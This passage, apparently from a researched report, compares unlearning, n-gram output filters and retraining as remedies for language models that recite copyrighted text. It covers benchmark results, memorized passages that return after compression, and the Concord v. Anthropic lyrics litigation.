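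The methods differed in how much they affected general ability. SimNPO with the test passages lowered Llama's score on a set of reasoning problems by 37.6 percentage points. UNDIAL with the same passages barely changed the average over six general tests, though it did some damage with the search results. RMU's effects varied most. With one set of search results, it lowered the average general score by 20.5 points and the factual score by 11.3, while removing only 37% of the target passages.

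### Losing the ability to quote

UNDIAL with the test passages came closest to verbatim suppression. It stopped all measured recitation of the targets with only a small loss of facts, but the models could also no longer recite 84% of the passages they had been able to recite from other works.

Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because works share so much language. The difference between songs and books is consistent with that explanation. Songs borrow more phrases from each other than books do, and when run with the test passages, SimNPO removed 99.5% of the extractable passages from other songs but 66.9% of those from other books. But the models had also trained much less on forgetting books, because a typical request contained only one or two.

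The models may also have learned to avoid recitation in general. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) showed in *ParaPO* that a model can learn this. They paired web passages that a Llama model had memorized with paraphrases and trained the model to prefer the paraphrases. The share of book excerpts it recited fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, even though the training used no passages from the book test.

In CleanSlate, the retain set consisted of 1,646 passages from Wikipedia articles, so the training did not reward a model for still being able to recite other songs. Adding some public domain poems and speeches to it might help, although Jha and colleagues did not test this.

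How much the loss matters depends on whether the text is under copyright. Almost every song in CleanSlate is, and a developer facing a lawsuit over one song would probably be glad if the model stopped reciting the others too. But most of the books are free for anyone to copy, so copyright doesn't require a model to stop reciting them. A student who asks for the opening of *The Communist Manifesto* should get it.

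Chen and colleagues measured this loss by asking models to recite poems and the openings of public domain books, given their titles. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce most of the text for 26.5% of them. After it unlearned a set of book excerpts through gradient ascent or NPO, the share fell to 17.0%, while its score on a broad academic exam stayed the same. The researchers' own method caused a much larger loss, cutting the share to 1.5%.

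They then trained a chatbot to follow an instruction in its system prompt that either allows or forbids copying. With copying allowed, it reproduced 27.5% of the public domain texts, compared with 28.0% before the training. With copying forbidden, its recitation of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. The model can therefore still recite famous quotations when copying is allowed, but the instruction applies to all texts at once, so in that setting it also recited 16.1% of the web passages, whoever owned them.

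### Did the facts survive?

Before unlearning, the six models answered an average of about 29% of CleanSlate's questions correctly, with five tries at each. After SimNPO, that average fell by 6.5 points, a loss of more than a fifth of their correct answers. Qwen3 8B fell by 21.9 points and lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers. After UNDIAL, the models lost an average of about 9% of their correct answers, far less than the 84% loss of extractable passages from other works.

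The two percentages are not really comparable, though, because the recitation test is much more sensitive to small changes in the model's probabilities. One hundred characters is about 25 tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 80%, the whole passage has a probability of $0.8^{25}$, or about 0.4%, and counts as extractable. At 75% per token, it drops to about 0.08% and counts as lost. The same change would hardly affect a one-word answer. Some of the apparent survival of facts is therefore due to how the researchers measured it.

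The questions also test knowledge that is more likely to survive suppression. Jha and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of two other language models could answer it, to exclude details that a model could know only by memorizing the work. The remaining questions cover better-known details, which are likely to appear in many sources. And the reported score combines questions about the 50 suppressed works with questions about the other works, so it could hide a larger loss of knowledge about the suppressed ones.

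Suppressing more works increases the loss on factual questions. When Jha and colleagues suppressed 100 works instead of 50 using UNDIAL and the test passages, the loss grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points for Llama and from 5.2 to 6.9 for Qwen. A music publisher might well ask for thousands of works to be suppressed.

It is also unclear how many of these answers a model should keep. Jha and colleagues excluded questions about a work's title, creator, year and genre, and asked only about details inside it. One question was what car the narrator of "C'mon N' Ride It" wants to be in the back of (an Impala). For novels and many songs, such details are fictional facts, which the law may treat as expression if a product supplies enough of them. The public loses less when a model forgets a detail that a songwriter made up than when it forgets where an earthquake struck.

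CleanSlate excludes the questions whose answers are most clearly free to use. After Eldan and Russinovich made a model forget Harry Potter, it denied that J. K. Rowling had written the series, and CleanSlate would not have caught that mistake. CoTaEval's questions about CNN articles are a better test of real-world facts, but Wei and colleagues did not use them to test UNDIAL or SimNPO.

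## What do unlearning, output filters and retraining each leave behind?

A developer who receives a complaint about the earthquake report can make the model unlearn the report, filter it out of the model's answers, or train a new model without it. Each can stop most word-for-word recitation, but they differ in what stays in the weights, whether the model can still rework the reporter's imagery, and which facts the model loses.

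| What is left | Unlearning | Output filter | Retraining without the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording in answers | Little, with a strong method | Little, while the filter is on | Some, learned from quotations and near-copies |
| Wording in the weights | Traces that may come back | All of it | Only what other documents contain |
| Close paraphrases | Some | Nearly all | Only what other documents support |
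| Shared facts | Often damaged | Kept | Kept |
| Exclusive facts | Partly lost | Kept | Lost |

### Stories after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun tested how unlearning affects a story as well as its wording. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and excerpts from Dutch literature written before 1900, with about three works by each of eleven authors. These works are out of copyright and stood in for modern ones. Because the model performed poorly on old Dutch, the researchers used other language models to translate the excerpts into modern Dutch and, separately, into English.

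For each excerpt, a language model wrote a request for a scene in the author's style that mentioned characters, settings or events from the excerpt. Scharrenberg and Sun trained one copy of Llama per language on about 500 pairs of requests and excerpts, until it reproduced the excerpts almost perfectly. They then used NPO, the gentler version of gradient ascent, to remove about 130 of the excerpts. For some authors they removed everything, and for others only certain books.

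The table gives average similarity to the excerpts the models had to forget, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first row combines exact matches with two measures of word overlap. The other rows come from PSALM, which uses a language model to grade similarity feature by feature.

| Measure | Original model (English / Dutch) | After training on the excerpts | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | Exact matches 0, word overlap about 0.15 to 0.20 |
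| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | About 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world-building | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | About 0.15 to 0.35 |

Story similarity also fell substantially, so NPO did much more than change a few words. But PSALM still rated some outputs as very similar or nearly identical to the originals, especially in their characters and world-building.

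The Dutch averages support Scharrenberg and Sun's conclusion that unlearning did not fully undo the training, since the story score was 0.04 before training and at least 0.15 after unlearning. For English, the score before training was 0.21, which is within the range of scores after unlearning. Scharrenberg and Sun also describe a statistical test of whether the unlearned models had returned to their starting point, but the figures they report compare the unlearned models with the trained ones, on works that nobody had asked to remove.

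The prompts are a bigger problem because the original model received prompts about abstract themes, while the unlearned models received the requests from training, which specified characters, settings and events. A model asked for a scene between a named miller and his daughter in a named village will write about them there, even if it was never trained on the book. Some of the remaining similarity may therefore come from the prompts. Giving the original model the same requests would show how much.

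Unlearning also affected the works that the models should have kept. The share of exact matches on those works fell from 100% to 55% in English and from 95% to 45% in Dutch, while the scores for style and story stayed at about 0.8 or higher. Here too, the models lost more of the exact wording than of the story. This comparison doesn't have the same flaw as the earlier one, because the models received the same kind of request before and after unlearning.

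A developer who tests only the works in the forget set may miss what the model retains. Scharrenberg and Sun cite 2025 research by Jia and colleagues, which found that a model can pass such a test and still reproduce material derived from the forgotten work, such as fan fiction.

### Text that comes back

Unlearned text can also return when somebody changes the model later. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and compression can erase such small changes. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, compression that rounds to the nearest tenth would store either value as 0.5.

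*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other knowledge. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal, and this rose to 83% when they were heavily compressed.

Later training can have a similar effect, even when the training text doesn't contain the lost passages. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025) found that training an unlearned model on general information about the Harry Potter books could make it recite passages from them again. In the 2026 experiments, training on Murakami's novels also brought back other authors' books, although those had been suppressed by chatbot training rather than unlearning.

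A company that runs its own chatbot can repeat its tests whenever it compresses or retrains the model. It can't do this for every version of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can compress them or train them further.

### How an output filter works

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A simple filter lists every n-gram in the protected text and checks whether any of them appears in the model's answer. If one does, the filter blocks the answer or has the model rewrite it. A text of $L$ words contains $L - n + 1$ n-grams, so with $n = 6$, the two sentences from the earthquake report, 22 words in total, produce 17.

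This is what the filter would do with three answers:

| Answer | Longest shared run | Filter | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday." | 8 words | Blocks | Free, because the wording merges with the fact |
| An essay on disaster reporting that quotes "the towers of Shinjuku swayed like commuters on the last train" in order to criticize it | 11 words | Blocks | Probably fair use |
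| "Shinjuku's high-rises rocked for eleven seconds, like passengers on a night train." | 3 words | Passes | The reporter's image with the nouns changed |

The filter would also pass an answer that reworked most of the reporter's images in this way.

Changing $n$ doesn't help. With $n = 3$, the filter would block the third answer, but only because of the words "for eleven seconds", which anyone may use. With $n = 12$, it would allow the factual sentence and the quotation, but also a copy of the whole article with every twelfth word changed. Even an otherwise exact copy can get through if the model adds a space or misspells a word, as CoTaEval's tests of MemFree showed.

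A person could go through the filter's list and remove the factual sentences and the prime minister's statement. A careful forget set needs the same sorting, but mistakes in a filter are much easier to correct. An engineer can delete an entry from the list in a minute, while restoring a fact to a model's weights takes more training.

No list can distinguish quotations by their purpose. The essay in the second row is probably lawful because it criticizes the sentence it quotes, but a rival newspaper would have a weaker defense for using the same eleven words in a report.

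An output filter does very little damage to facts because it doesn't change the model. If it blocks "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday", the model can write "Tokyo had a magnitude 6.2 earthquake on Monday" instead, but only if the system asks it to try again. If the system refuses to answer, it withholds the fact along with the wording.

### Concord v. Anthropic

Filters suit song lyrics better than news because lyrics contain few facts that a filter could withhold from users. In October 2023, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs, by artists including Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys (The News International, *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics*, 2026). The publishers asked for an early injunction requiring Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against lyrics in Claude's answers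 and to stop using the publishers' lyrics to train future models.

The two sides settled the first part themselves. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to keep its "Guardrails" on Claude's inputs and outputs and to apply consistent ones to new models. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic has to investigate, then say how and when it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the judge.

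Under the agreement, the guardrails are judged by their results, and the publishers can complain about derivative works as well as exact copies. The agreement doesn't describe how the guardrails work or set how many words Claude may repeat. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing an order that an engineer can test, although the two sides may still disagree about whether a particular answer is derivative.

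Judge Eumi Lee refused the second part of the injunction. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she found it overbroad and poorly defined. It could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones the publishers had not yet acquired, and Anthropic would have had no clear way to find out which songs it covered.

The guardrails later helped the publishers in another way. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reports that Lee allowed all the copyright claims to proceed because the guardrails "prove" that Anthropic knew its users were generating lyrics. "Prove" is too strong for a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which decides only whether a claim is plausible. Still, developers may hesitate to install safeguards if courts treat them as evidence of knowledge. The point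 now matters less in this case. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the publishers in April 2026 dropped their claims that it was responsible for users' infringement.

Both sides have asked for summary judgment. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs still in the case. They also complain about garbled and mixed versions of the lyrics, and about new lyrics that compete with human songwriters' work. They argue that training on the lyrics can't be fair use, because Anthropic wanted Claude to be able to answer requests for those lyrics.

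Anthropic answers that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, a use it considers transformative. It blames the outputs on the people who wrote the prompts, many of whom worked for the publishers. Anthropic also says it has long used the safeguards and later strengthened them, but the publishers say it added them only after the lawsuit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

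Lee heard the motions on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to fair use both for the training and for some "mash-up" lyrics. At another hearing that month, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not ruled as of October 24. In early November, a California judge dismissed separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

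The categories Lee asked about matter for the choice of remedy. An n-gram filter would catch complete lyrics and mash-ups that contain long pieces of real songs. It would almost never catch new lyrics in an existing songwriter's style. If Lee decides that only the complete lyrics infringe, a good filter could prevent nearly all the infringing output.

### Training again without the work

Retraining seems cleaner, but the developer first has to decide which text counts as the work, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues, models still produced about 40% of the completions after exact copies were deleted, but only about 1% after the deletion of every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. These shares stayed fairly stable across models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

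Liu and colleagues picked some of the surviving completions at random and searched the original training data for their sources. In every case they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, because a single changed word prevents an exact match. They found no passage that a model seemed to have composed creatively.

Unlearning methods therefore have no single retrained model to match. Even a method that perfectly matched a model retrained after exact deletion could leave much of the copyright owner's original complaint unresolved.

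The stricter deletion also removes more facts. The newspaper's sentence contains the five-word run "magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on", which many other newspapers will have printed. If each word is one token, the rule would delete those words from the other newspapers too, including the location of the earthquake. The output filter had the same problem with this sentence, but a mistake in the training data is much harder to correct because the developer has to train the model again.

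### What recitation proves

A model's ability to recite a work is the obvious evidence that its developer copied it. In their motion, the music publishers argue that Claude's lyrics are so "strikingly similar" to theirs that independent creation is impossible. Liu and colleagues' results support this kind of argument for long, original passages, since for every surviving completion they traced, the training data contained closely related text. But their models were small, and they expect larger models to be better at assembling a text from pieces.

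A developer who searches the training data for a novel's exact sentences and finds none may still have a model that can reproduce them. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models briefly on altered versions of recent texts. No altered version shared a long enough run of tokens with its original to count as a match, but some of the models could then complete the original text, including an excerpt from a Google blog post. A dishonest developer could train on altered copies so that a search of its data finds no match, and an honest one could get the same result by accident if its data contained many imperfect copies.

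Recitation also can't show which copy a model learned from. A model may have learned a song from a fan's transcription without being trained on the publisher's text. This is seldom a good defense, since copying from a copy can also infringe, but it matters when a developer is accused of downloading a particular pirated file.

### The price of retraining

Bogen and colleagues say that retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive. Meta reports that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, took about 7 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, retraining it without that novel would cost about $14 million, plus the cost of finding all the novel's copies in the training data.

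Some methods reduce the computation needed for retraining by organizing training in advance, so that a deletion requires repeating only part of it. Bogen and colleagues call this structural removal and say that it gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. As with full retraining, the model can still learn the text from any copies that remain in the data.

If a company waits until it next trains a model to remove a work, the main added cost is searching the training data for it. But the old model still contains the work and remains available until the company withdraws that model, and nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

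### Matching the remedy to the legal aim

A filter is the sensible first choice for stopping infringing output from a chatbot that a company runs itself. It is cheap, it leaves the model's factual knowledge intact, and the company can correct it quickly. The filter should have the model reword a blocked answer instead of refusing, and the company needs another check for close paraphrases, probably with people reviewing the doubtful ones. A filter does little for open-weight models because anyone can run them without it. Unlearning is the better option for those models, if the text stays hidden after compression and further training.

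A filter can't satisfy a court that treats the weights as an infringing copy, as the Munich court did. Unlearning might, if the court asks only whether somebody could extract the text with reasonable effort. If the court wants even traces of the text gone, the developer would have to remove the official text, near-copies and long quotations from the training data and then retrain.

Only retraining without the work can undo its use in training. Unlearning starts from weights that the work helped shape, including whatever the model learned from it about writing in general. Retraining makes sense if a court decides that the training was unlawful, although a judge might still award money instead. It is a poor remedy for recitation, because the new model may still recite passages of the work that other documents quote.
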